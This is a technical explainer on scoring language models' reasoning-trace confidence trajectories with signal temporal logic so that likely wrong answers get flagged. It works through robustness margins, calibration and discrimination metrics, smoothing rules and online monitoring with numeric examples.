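# Monitoring reasoning traces with temporal logic to flag unreliable model conclusions

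## What is a confidence trajectory, and what would a monitor look for in it?

Many current language models answer a hard question by writing pages of working, including false starts and checks, before giving a short final answer. The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace. The model picks each word of the trace from a probability distribution, and anyone who runs the model can record the probability of each word it picked. In order, these probabilities form a confidence trajectory, which rises and falls as the reasoning goes on.

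Temporal-logic monitoring uses changes in a model's confidence during its reasoning to assess its final answer. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language in which engineers state how a measured quantity, such as a voltage, should behave over time. An STL monitor compares a confidence trajectory with a pattern such as "confidence never drops sharply" and returns a score or a flag for the final answer. The monitor has no access to the right answer and does not parse the argument, so it works only if the trajectory's shape carries enough information about the final answer.

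### From tokens to steps

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and all the text so far. It then adds one token to the text and repeats the computation. If the model gives "144" a probability of 0.98 after "12 × 12 =" and picks it, its confidence in that token is 0.98. These probabilities depend on the preceding text, including any mistakes, so a model that has written a wrong intermediate result may well copy it into the next line with a probability close to 1.

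Entropy is a different quantity. It depends on the whole distribution and not on the chosen token alone:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) gives cases that show why entropy and the chosen token's probability are not interchangeable. If a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives "the" 0.95 and spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over all the other tokens, the entropy is about 1.07 bits. If it splits its probability evenly between "the" and "a", the entropy is 1 bit. The entropies are nearly the same, but the chosen token has a probability of 0.95 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Both measures indicate doubt only in a third case, where the model gives "the"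 0.15 and spreads the rest over a thousand alternatives, which makes the entropy about 9 bits.

Papers in this literature define "confidence" differently, so a finding about one measure may not hold for another. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for the negative average log-probability of the few most likely tokens. This number is high when the distribution has a sharp peak, because the other tokens in the average then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. It doesn't depend on which token the model picked.

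Confidence varies sharply from token to token, because the second half of a common phrase is almost certain while the first word of a sentence rarely is. *Confidence over Time* (Mao, Venkat and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the text into consecutive segments, or steps, and takes the mean probability of the chosen tokens in each. A step of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.95 has a stepwise confidence of 0.8. The sequence of these means is the signal that the paper's temporal-logic formulas describe.

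*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning traces lack clean step boundaries, so one has to choose whether to cut them at sentences, paragraphs or what looks like a unit of argument. Mao and colleagues require only that the cutting be consistent within a task, and they list its coarseness as a limitation of their method. The choice can change whether a monitor flags a trace. For example, if a paragraph of 100 tokens contains one sentence of 20 tokens at 0.5 confidence and every other token is at 0.95, the trajectory drops to 0.5 when the trace is cut by sentence. When it is cut by paragraph, the low scores are averaged into a single value of 0.86, and a formula that forbids sharp drops may not flag it.

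### Next token or final answer?

A model's next token can be uncertain even when its final answer is hardly in doubt. For example, the model may give neither "Let x be the price" nor "Suppose the price is x" a high probability, although the choice doesn't affect the answer. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore distinguish trace uncertainty, which concerns the next token, from answer uncertainty, which concerns the final answer. To measure answer uncertainty, they return to each point in the trace and compute how probable the model's eventual answer was at that point. This takes an additional pass through the model at every step. It also requires that the answer already exist, so in this form the measure is better suited to studying finished traces than to interrupting bad ones.

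*Think or Not?* (2025) measures entropy over the possible answers. This entropy falls consistently along traces that end in a correct answer, and on commonsense questions most of the fall comes early. But in the five models Grünefeld and colleagues studied, next-token uncertainty, not answer uncertainty, accounted for most of the power to predict whether the answer was right. This suits temporal-logic monitors like those in *Confidence over Time*, which use only next-token probabilities.

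### Why not a single number?

The obvious score for a whole answer, the product of its token probabilities, penalizes length. The product is the probability that the model would write exactly that text, and because every factor is below 1, each further token lowers it. At 0.95 per token, an answer of 100 tokens scores about 0.006 and one of 1,000 tokens about 5 × 10⁻²³, although the model was equally sure of each token in both. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured this length bias in the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on tasks including translation and school mathematics.

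The penalty can even help by accident. Wrong solutions to mathematics problems tend to be long, so a score with this penalty may detect them just by measuring length. *TokUR* (2025) found that length alone, without any probabilities, was a competitive signal of wrong reasoning.

Taking the mean instead of the product removes the crude penalty, but Vashurin and colleagues found that per-token averages make long outputs look more certain. The mean also hides sudden drops in confidence, which is a bigger problem for monitoring. For traces of ten equally long steps, one with every step at 0.86 has the same mean as one with nine steps at 0.92 and a tenth at 0.32. If the drop at the tenth step marks where the argument broke, averaging removes the information a monitor needs.

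Fu and colleagues criticize averaging confidence over a whole trace. They report that sharp drops in confidence, often around words like "wait" and "however", tend to precede errors. They compared several summaries of their own confidence measure on 30 competition problems, with 4,096 traces each. Confidence in the least confident tenth of a trace and confidence in its final stretch each separated right answers from wrong ones better than the overall mean did. The overall mean also can't be computed until the trace ends, which is too late to stop a bad trace halfway.

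The hypothesis under test is that right and wrong traces differ in how confidence moves, not only in its level. Mao and colleagues call these distinct patterns "temporal confidence signatures". If wrong traces were simply less confident from beginning to end, an average would catch them and temporal logic would add nothing. The logic is useful only if traces with the same average confidence differ in their chances of being right depending on where the highs and lows fall.

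Grünefeld and colleagues provide some early support. They summarised each trace by its mean uncertainty at the start, middle and end, and by the slope and fit of a straight line through the whole trace. On most of their measures, wrong traces had higher next-token uncertainty than correct ones at every stage. In almost all cases, the uncertainty of wrong traces also fell less as the trace went on, although the paper's discussion section reverses this finding about the slope, contradicting its own feature analysis. Correct and wrong traces therefore differ in both the level of uncertainty and how it changes, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics and logic problems. It is harder to tell how much the change adds once the level is known.

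A monitor that relies on confidence may miss errors of omission, because overlooking an exception need not lower the probability of any token the model writes. Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025) give an example from school mathematics in *Temporalizing Confidence*. A model was asked whether "x > −9" is a sufficient condition, a necessary condition, or both for the angle between the vectors (2, 3) and (x, 6) to be acute. It answered "both", with a confidence of 0.99 from its token probabilities. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the model overlooked the case x = 4, where the vectors point the same way and the angle is zero.

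*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that tokens chosen with high confidence, correct or not, are in principle invisible to a monitor that takes the model's entropy as its baseline. In its test on artificial token streams, a monitor of this type flagged 42% of the streams in which a model repeats itself with full confidence and 63% of the healthy streams. The test demonstrates a real mechanism but doesn't estimate how often it occurs, because the streams were constructed to isolate it. A monitor of token confidence can catch a confident error only if the error has a detectable effect elsewhere in the trace.

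### What a monitor does, and how to grade it

The term "monitor" comes from engineering. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, describe a procedure that treats the system as a black box and checks each run against a specification. It catches faults without proving the system correct. A monitor of reasoning traces is similarly limited, since it reads one trajectory and returns one score or flag.

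The response to a flagged trace depends on the setting. The system can withhold the answer (abstain), discard the trace and sample another, or send the answer to a person. Fu and colleagues discard traces while the model is still writing them. They use 16 complete traces to set a threshold, then stop generating any later trace once its confidence, averaged over a sliding window, falls below that threshold. *Temporalizing Confidence* focuses on classrooms, where a student may be unable to tell a fluent wrong solution from a right one and a teacher could review the doubtful cases. A false alarm wastes a little computing time if the system samples another trace, and some of the teacher's time if it refers the answer.

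All of these uses need a score that is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. This property is called discrimination, though *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) calls it "failure prediction". It is easy to confuse with calibration, which means that the stated confidence matches the observed share of correct answers. For example, if a score is calibrated, seven in ten of the answers it puts at 70% are right.

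The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|, summed over the groups b.

The Brier score, which needs no groups, is the mean of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures. The AUROC measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher score. The AUROC is the share of such bets won, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Coverage is the share of answers that the monitor lets through at a given threshold.

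Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and that a score puts every answer at 0.7. All the answers fall into one group, with accuracy 0.7 and mean confidence 0.7, so the ECE is 0. The Brier score is (70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²)/100 = 0.21. Every bet is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The score is perfectly calibrated and cannot flag a single error, since any threshold passes all 100 answers or none. Other scores for the same 100 answers come out very differently:

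| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Result as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | Passes all or none |
| 0.9 for 60 answers (54 right), 0.4 for 40 answers (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | Coverage 60%, accuracy 90% |
| 0.25 for every right answer, 0.15 for every wrong one | 0.57 | 0.40 | 1 | Coverage 70%, accuracy 100% |

The score in the bottom row is an ideal monitor despite its very poor calibration. Specialists already know about both extremes. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a score can have zero ECE and still discriminate no better than chance, and *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) warns of perfect discrimination without calibration.

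For flagging errors, discrimination has to come before calibration. Given some answers with known outcomes, one can rescale scores of 0.25 and 0.15 into calibrated probabilities without changing their ranking, but no rescaling can produce a ranking if every answer has the same score. This priority is disputed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the AUROC, which measures discrimination, is harder to interpret and less useful in deployment because it ignores whether the confidence numbers mean anything. Calibration does matter for a rule like "refer the answer to a teacher if the chance of error exceeds one in five", which needs a score that behaves like a probability.

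The Brier score reflects both properties but depends heavily on how easy the questions are. A constant score equal to the model's accuracy p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a model that is right 70% of the time and 0.03 for one that is right 97% of the time. A very low Brier score on an easy test therefore proves very little. This matters for temporal-logic monitors because Mao and colleagues evaluate theirs primarily by ECE and Brier score.

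### Where the idea comes from

Temporal logic entered computer science as a way to reason about programs. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, reduced the correctness of a program to two notions: invariance, where a property holds throughout a run, and eventuality, where one situation guarantees that another will follow, as when an operating system eventually grants every request. Such programs move between discrete states. In 2004 Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL) to state these kinds of properties about signals that vary continuously, such as voltages. An example in their later overview requires a circuit's signal to always stay below 6 in absolute value and, within 600 time units of a trigger, to fall below 1 and remain there for at least 300. The 2025 paper by Mao and colleagues appears to be the first to apply STL to a language model's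 stepwise confidence, using multiple-choice mathematics questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination. Two of its requirements are that confidence should rise above a threshold at some point, which is an eventuality in Pnueli's sense, and that it should never drop abruptly, which is an invariance.

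## How does temporal logic turn a trajectory into a score?

STL builds long statements out of simple comparisons and scores them by combining the scores of their parts. Suppose a model writes a reasoning trace of five steps with these stepwise confidences:

s = (0.92, 0.88, 0.61, 0.85, 0.90)

Confidence starts high, dips at the third step and recovers. The trace breaks the rules "confidence is always at least 0.7" (STL score −0.09) and "confidence never drops by more than 0.2 from one step to the next" (−0.07), but it satisfies the rule "the last two steps are at least 0.8" (+0.05). The thresholds here are arbitrary. In practice, researchers choose them by hand or fit them to data.

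### Building a formula

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, a comparison such as s ≥ 0.7 that is true or false at each step. In *Confidence over Time*, Mao and colleagues combine predicates with five operators: not (¬), and (∧), or (∨), always (□) and eventually (◇). They leave out STL's "until" operator, which requires one condition to stay true until another becomes true. "Always" and "eventually" each apply over a time window [a, b], measured in steps forward from the current one.

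At step t, a formula has both a truth value and a robustness ρ, the signed margin by which the signal satisfies or violates it.

| Formula | True at step t if | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|---|
| s ≥ c | the confidence at t is at least c | s(t) − c |
| ¬φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at t | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one of them is true at t | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
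| □[a,b] φ | φ is true at every step from t + a to t + b | the minimum of ρ(φ) over those steps |
| ◇[a,b] φ | φ is true at some step from t + a to t + b | the maximum of ρ(φ) over those steps |

The formula's value at step 1 is the score for the whole trace. In a five-step trace, the window [0, 4], counted from step 1, covers every step and [3, 4] covers the last two, so "the last two steps are at least 0.8" becomes □[3,4](s ≥ 0.8). A three-step trace has no steps in the window [3, 4], and because the minimum of an empty set is +∞ by the usual convention, every such trace would get a perfect score. The software from *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020) avoids this by padding the trace with its last value.

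STL expresses order by nesting one formula inside another. One of the patterns that Mao and colleagues found in their data is called "Recovery" and has the form ◇(low) ∧ ◇(high). If "low" means at most 0.7 and "high" means at least 0.85, the example trace satisfies this formula with a score of +0.07. A trace with the same five values in descending order, (0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.61), gets the same score even though it collapses at the end and never recovers, because the formula requires a low step and a high step in either order. The nested formula ◇(low ∧ ◇(high)) requires a high step at or after the low one. It gives +0.05 for the example and −0.15 for the collapsing trace.

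### From verdict to margin

A true/false verdict is the same whether a signal satisfies a rule narrowly or by a wide margin. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, illustrate this with a rule that a signal falling below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. They plot two signals that both satisfy the rule, but one does so by such a small margin that a little noise makes it fail.

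In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, Donzé and Maler show that going from truth values to margins takes only a small change. If true is +1 and false is −1, "and" is a minimum, "or" is a maximum and "not" is a change of sign. For "always at least 0.7", the five steps of the example give +1, +1, −1, +1 and +1. The minimum is −1, so the formula is false. Robustness keeps these rules but replaces each predicate's +1 or −1 with the value's distance from the threshold.

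A plain STL predicate tests a signal's value at a single moment, so it can't detect a drop from one step to the next. Both papers by Mao and colleagues therefore compute a second signal, the change Δ(t) = s(t) − s(t−1), and apply predicates to that. In the example, the changes are −0.04, −0.27, +0.24 and +0.05.

| Rule | Formula | Margins at each step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at least 0.7 | □[0,4](s ≥ 0.7) | 0.22, 0.18, −0.09, 0.15, 0.20 | −0.09 |
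| Never drops by more than 0.2 | □[1,4](Δ ≥ −0.2) | 0.16, −0.07, 0.44, 0.25 | −0.07 |
| Last two steps at least 0.8 | □[3,4](s ≥ 0.8) | 0.05, 0.10 | +0.05 |

A positive score means the formula is true, and a negative score means it is false. If the score is zero, the formula could be either. For example, a confidence of exactly 0.7 satisfies s ≥ 0.7 and violates s > 0.7, but the score is zero for both.

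### What the margin guarantees

The score is a safety margin against disturbances of the signal. If a formula has a nonzero score ρ on a trajectory, it keeps its truth value when every value of the trajectory shifts by less than |ρ|, in any direction. Fainekos and Pappas proved this for Metric Temporal Logic, a close relative of STL, and Donzé and Maler restated it for STL.

If every confidence value moves by less than 0.05, every margin s − c also moves by less than 0.05. The minimum or maximum of a set of numbers can't move further than the number that moves most, and changing a number's sign doesn't change how far it moves. The final score therefore moves by less than 0.05, so a score of +0.05 stays positive. In the example, rounding errors below 0.05 could not overturn the verdict that the confidence values for the last two steps are at least 0.8.

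The true margin may be larger than the score. For example, a step with a confidence of 0.4 satisfies the formula (s ≥ 0.3) ∨ (s ≤ 0.5), but so would a step with any other confidence, so no disturbance could make the formula false. The score is still only 0.1, because each side of the "or" has a margin of 0.1 and the score is the larger of the two. Fainekos and Pappas showed that the score equals the true margin when a trajectory satisfies a formula built only from predicates, "and" and "always". The rule about the last two steps has this form, so its margin of 0.05 is exact.

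For rules about change, the tolerated disturbance is only half the score, because the two confidence values being compared can shift in opposite directions. In the example, confidence drops from 0.88 at the second step to 0.61 at the third, which violates "never drops by more than 0.2" by 0.07. If the second value falls by 0.04 and the third rises by 0.04, the drop shrinks from 0.27 to 0.19 and the trace passes. The verdict is therefore guaranteed only if each confidence value changes by less than 0.035.

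This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Donzé and Maler state the guarantee for the quantities inside the predicates, which they call secondary signals, and here that quantity is Δ. In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, Das, Monir and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the score can change by at most a constant times the largest disturbance of the signal. The constant comes from the predicates, and taking minimums and maximums does not increase it. It is 1 for a threshold on confidence and 2 for a threshold on the change between steps.

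The guarantee also assumes that the timing stays the same. If the dip in the example came one step later, the trace would be (0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.61, 0.90), and the score for the last two steps would fall from +0.05 to −0.19. Donzé and Maler define a separate measure, time robustness, for how far events can shift before the verdict changes. This limitation matters for reasoning traces because the number of steps depends on whether a step is a sentence or a paragraph, and it also changes when the model is asked the same question again. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) extends the result about disturbances to random signals, but only those that vary continuously in time, which a sequence of steps does not.

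The guarantee applies only to the signal, not to whether the answer is true. A trace with a confidence of 0.99 at every step scores +0.29 on "always at least 0.7", whether its answer is right or wrong. The score establishes that confidence stays above 0.7, but only empirical testing, not a theorem about STL, can show whether this predicts a correct answer.

The score is not a probability either, but Mao and colleagues use it almost directly as one in *Temporalizing Confidence*. They set negative scores to zero and take the rest as the confidence in the answer. Under "eventually at least 0.7", the example gets a confidence of 0.22, and even a perfect trajectory would get at most 0.3. Setting negative scores to zero also discards information, because under "always at least 0.7" a trajectory that dips to 0.69 and one that dips to 0.10 both get zero.

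Their later paper, *Confidence over Time*, uses a smoother conversion that turns a score ρ into σ(αρ + β), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and the program learns α and β from examples with known outcomes. With α = 10 and β = 0, a score of −0.09 becomes 0.29 and a score of +0.05 becomes 0.62. For a single formula, this conversion can improve calibration, but it doesn't change the order of the traces if α is positive.

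### One score with two signs

Because negation only changes the sign, some formulas that look like separate tests are the same test. "Confidence is always at least 0.7" is false exactly when confidence is below 0.7 at some step. For "eventually at most 0.7", the margins of the example are −0.22, −0.18, +0.09, −0.15 and −0.20, and their maximum is +0.09. For "always at least 0.7", the score was −0.09. The two scores are mirror images for every possible trajectory:

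max(0.7 − s) = −min(s − 0.7)

Mao and colleagues sort their formulas into positive patterns, typical of correct reasoning, and negative patterns, typical of failure. At equal thresholds, three of the four representative negative patterns in *Confidence over Time* are negations of positive ones. "Eventually low" negates "always high", "low at some point near the end" negates "high throughout the end", and "a sharp drop somewhere" negates "never a sharp drop". Checking both patterns in such a pair therefore gives no more information than checking one.

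The score for "always at least c" is the lowest confidence in the trace minus c, so changing c doesn't change how the traces rank. Lowering c from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the example's score from −0.09 to +0.01 and turns a violation into a pass, but it also raises every other trace's score by 0.1. The AUROC therefore stays the same. At any threshold, this formula ranks answers by their lowest stepwise confidence, and "never drops by more than ε" ranks them by their largest single drop.

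Thresholds do affect the ranking when a formula combines several predicates, because they help determine which margin is smallest. They also affect it when they differ between questions, as in the full method of *Confidence over Time*.

### What minimum and maximum discard

The score for "always at least 0.7" depends only on the lowest of the five confidence values. A trace with a confidence of 0.61 at every step scores −0.09, the same as the example with its single dip. Sorting the example's values in ascending order also leaves the score at −0.09, because the minimum is the same. So an "always" or "eventually" formula with a simple threshold and a window over the whole trace uses no temporal information. Order matters only for formulas with a narrower window, a predicate on change or a nested operator. "Never drops by more than 0.2" scores −0.07 on the original trace and +0.22 on the sorted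 one, which has no drops.

Donzé and Maler point out the same weakness for the maximum. In their example, one signal stays positive for much of a time window and another has only a brief positive spike. Both get the same score for "eventually positive" if their peaks are equally high. The score is also vulnerable to noise because it depends on a single point, and a long trace has more chances for one odd step to set the minimum.

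Engineers have proposed several replacements. Soft-min and soft-max are smooth approximations in which every step has some influence and the most extreme steps have the most. Leung and colleagues give two versions of each. For margins m₁ to mₙ, the versions of soft-min are:

Log-sum-exp: −(1/β) log Σ exp(−βmᵢ)

Weighted mean: Σ mᵢ exp(−βmᵢ) / Σ exp(−βmᵢ)

In both the log-sum-exp version and the weighted mean, a positive number β controls the sharpness, and the score approaches the true minimum as β grows. The log-sum-exp version is always below the true minimum, by up to log(n)/β for n steps, so it can give a negative score to a trace that satisfies the rule. The weighted mean errs in the other direction. In the example, the true minimum is −0.09, and at β = 10 the log-sum-exp version gives −0.113 while the weighted mean gives −0.034. At β = 5 the weighted mean gives +0.048, a positive score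 for a trace that violates the rule.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, criticize smooth approximations because a positive score then proves that the signal satisfies the formula only if the score exceeds the approximation error. Mao and colleagues use soft-min and soft-max in *Confidence over Time*, so the guarantee of Fainekos and Pappas applies to their scores only after allowing for that error.

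Mehdipour and colleagues propose an average that always has the correct sign. Their method first halves each margin. If any step violates an "always" formula, the method sets the positive margins to zero and averages all the margins, including the zeros. The halved margins of the example are 0.11, 0.09, −0.045, 0.075 and 0.10, so the score is −0.045/5 = −0.009. The trace that stays at 0.61 has five violations and scores −0.045, so this method distinguishes one bad step from five. If no step violates the formula, the method uses a geometric mean. It adds 1 to each halved margin, multiplies the results, takes the nth root and subtracts 1.

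This average also has drawbacks. It no longer measures how large a disturbance the result can tolerate, which is still 0.09 in the example. One bad step counts for less in a longer trace, because the method divides by the number of steps. The score also jumps at the threshold. If the third step of the example rises from 0.699 to 0.701, the score goes from −0.0001 to +0.074, because the positive margins start to count.

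Leung and colleagues offer a third option, a weighted sum of the margins. With equal weights of one fifth, the example scores +0.132, which is the mean confidence of 0.832 minus the threshold of 0.7. The score now tests whether confidence is at least 0.7 on average rather than at every step, so it adds nothing to the overall mean that temporal logic was meant to improve on.

| Score for "always at least 0.7" | Example trace | 0.61 at every step |
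|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | −0.090 | −0.090 |
| Soft-min, log-sum-exp, β = 10 | −0.113 | −0.251 |
| Soft-min, weighted mean, β = 10 | −0.034 | −0.090 |
| Soft-min, weighted mean, β = 5 | +0.048 | −0.090 |
| Average of Mehdipour and colleagues | −0.009 | −0.045 |
| Equal-weight sum | +0.132 | −0.090 |

Smooth scores are popular mainly because they suit gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Gradient descent uses the rate at which the score changes with each input or threshold. Leung and colleagues translate an STL formula into a chain of elementary operations, so that ordinary machine-learning software can compute these rates automatically. With an exact minimum, the rate is 1 for the third step of the example and 0 for the other four, so a program learns from only one step at a time. With the log-sum-exp version at β = 10, the rate is about 0.79 for the third step,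 and the rates for the other four add up to about 0.21.

The same method can fit a formula's thresholds to data or use the score to train the model itself. The original software processes a signal step by step. Its successor, *STLCG++* (2025), instead uses a masking technique that is more efficient on long sequences.

### Scoring an unfinished trace

Stopping a bad trace early would save computation, but some formulas can't be judged true or false until the trace ends. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) handle this by replacing the single score with an interval that contains every final score the trace could still get. If the upper end is negative, the formula is already false. If the lower end is positive, it is already true. Otherwise, the result depends on the rest of the trace.

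Stepwise confidence lies between 0 and 1, so these intervals are easy to work out for the example. The table below adds the rule "eventually at least 0.95", which the trace never meets. Its intervals are calculated without knowing in advance how many steps the model will write.

| After step | Always at least 0.7 | Eventually at least 0.95 | Last two steps at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 to 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.05 | −0.80 to 0.20 |
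| 2 | −0.70 to 0.18 | −0.03 to 0.05 | −0.80 to 0.20 |
| 3 | −0.70 to −0.09 | −0.03 to 0.05 | −0.80 to 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.70 to −0.09 | −0.03 to 0.05 | −0.80 to 0.20 |
| 5 (end) | −0.09 | −0.03 | +0.05 |

"Always at least 0.7" fails at the third step, whatever the later confidences are, so a monitor can report the failure without waiting for the last two steps. The failure of "eventually at least 0.95" isn't certain until the trace ends, because any later step might still reach 0.95. A monitor can confirm that "eventually" holds as soon as one step reaches the threshold, but it needs the complete trace to confirm "always".

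In either case, a rule about the last two steps can't be given a final score until the model stops, because only then is it clear which steps are the last. One could apply the rule to the latest two steps at any time, but the result would be provisional. In the example, it would be −0.19 after the third and fourth steps and +0.05 after the fifth.

Fu and colleagues' method for stopping traces early fits this scheme. If the sliding average drops below their threshold, it violates an STL "always" formula, so the verdict can't change later. The verdict doesn't establish whether the trace leads to a wrong answer.

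Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a simpler scheme for robots in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*. It scores the trace so far and raises an alert when the score turns negative. In one example, a robot must not be holding an object. The margins at four successive moments are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.019, and the alert comes at the fourth, when the gripper closes on the object. This scheme works well for "always", but for "eventually" it would raise a false alert from the first step until the awaited event happened.

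The time saved by early stopping depends on when the breaches occur. Deshmukh and colleagues tested their monitor on simulations of car components, among other systems. In most experiments it saved 10 to 20% of the simulation time and added less than 1% overhead.

### Features added to the logic

Some formulas in *Confidence over Time* contain quantities that basic STL can't express. One template limits the variance of confidence over the whole trace. Another, "ConfidenceGain", requires the mean confidence near the end to exceed the mean near the start by some amount. A third kind of predicate compares each step with the trace's mean and standard deviation. A basic STL predicate depends only on the values at one moment, so a program has to compute these statistics separately and supply them to the formula.

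One extension of the logic, STL\*, has operators that store the signal's value at one moment so that a formula can compare it with later values. *Fast Robust Monitoring for Signal Temporal Logic with Value Freezing Operators (STL\*)* (2024) presents an algorithm for computing robustness in STL\*. Mao and colleagues don't use such an extension. They limit variance by comparing a single number with a threshold, without using "always" or "eventually".

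The example's variance is 0.0129, so a limit of 0.01 gives a score of −0.0029. Its mean confidence is 0.90 over the first two steps and 0.875 over the last two, so requiring confidence to rise at all gives a score of −0.025. Computing either score requires the complete trace.

These scores are also hard to combine with the others. Variance is in squared units and can't exceed 0.25 for numbers between 0 and 1, so its margins tend to be small. Joining the variance limit to "always at least 0.7" with "and" gives the example a score of −0.09, the smaller of the two margins. It would get the same score if its variance were within the limit. Mehdipour and colleagues normalize their signals to a common range partly to make such comparisons meaningful.

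These additions affect what one can conclude from a monitor's results. Comparing the start of a trajectory with its end captures change over time, but a two-line calculation could do the same without temporal logic. If a monitor's accuracy came from such features, the result would support using confidence trajectories, but it would not show that temporal logic is the right tool for reading them.

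## Where do the formulas come from?

People can write a monitor's formulas based on their idea of good reasoning, or a program can find them by comparing traces that end in right answers with traces that end in wrong ones. In *Temporalizing Confidence*, Mao and colleagues wrote three formulas by hand. In *Confidence over Time*, they used a program to search for formulas, then trained a small neural network to adjust the thresholds for each question.

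### Three formulas written by hand

Mao and colleagues wrote their formulas by hand to describe how confidence should change if the reasoning goes well. As before, Δ is the change in confidence from one step to the next.

| Name | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually confident | ◇(c > τ) | Confidence exceeds τ at some step |
| Always stable | □(Δ ≥ −ε) | Confidence never drops by more than ε in one step |
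| Locally smooth | □(−δ ≤ Δ ≤ δ) | Confidence never moves by more than δ in one step, up or down |

Each formula applies within a time window. With the same limits, "locally smooth" is stricter than "always stable" because it also forbids sharp rises in confidence. The paper argues that a sudden rise after an uncertain step is misleading, since later steps depend on the uncertain one. But a model's confidence may also rise sharply in a single step when it notices and corrects a mistake, and "locally smooth" penalizes both cases equally.

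Mao and colleagues set the limits by running a grid search on a held-out validation set, trying every combination from a list of values. Even hand-written formulas therefore need some answers with known outcomes.

The same intuition about sudden rises led them to modify the trajectory before applying a formula. They tested four reshaping rules, where c(t) is the original confidence and c′(t) is the reshaped value:

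- **Causal minimum smoothing:** c′(t) = min(c(t), m(t) + δ), where m(t) is the lowest confidence at any earlier step.
- **Exponential decay smoothing:** c′(t) = αc(t) + (1 − α) × (1/t) Σ c(i), summed over all earlier steps i.
- **Monotonic penalty smoothing:** c′(t) = (c(t−1) + c(t))/2 if c(t−1) < τ and c(t) > c(t−1). Otherwise c′(t) = c(t).
- **Guarded smoothing:** c′(t) = τ + ε if c(t−1) < τ and c(t) > τ + ε. Otherwise c′(t) = c(t).

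The table applies these rules to the trace from the previous section, with δ = ε = 0.05, τ = 0.7 and α = 0.5.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Causal minimum | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Exponential decay | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Monotonic penalty | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
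| Guarded | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Under causal minimum smoothing, one weak step limits the confidence of every later step, whereas under the monotonic penalty and guarded rules it affects only the step right after it.

Exponential decay smoothing is misnamed, because it gives all earlier steps equal weight. The paper describes it as blending in the average of past values, but the printed equation divides the sum of t − 1 values by t, which makes the first smoothed values too low. The smoothing also hides the drops that the formula "never drops by more than 0.2" is supposed to detect. In the example, the drop at the third step shrinks from 0.27 to about 0.07, so the formula's score rises from −0.07 to about +0.14. With the divisor corrected, the score is still positive, at about +0.06. Yet this combination of smoothing rule and formula gave the paper's lowest calibration error.

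### Mining formulas from recorded signals

Engineers often have recordings of a machine but no complete list of the properties it should have. Specification mining infers likely properties from the recordings. *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) compares 15 mining procedures for signal temporal logic (STL). Some only fill in the numbers in a template that a person supplies, while others also find the formula's structure. The procedures also differ in the data they need.

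*Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) computes every parameter setting that makes a template true for a single signal. For instance, the template □[0,b](s ≥ μ) means that s is at least μ at each of the first b + 1 steps. For the example trace, μ can be at most 0.92 if b is 0, at most 0.88 if b is 1, and at most 0.61 if b is larger.

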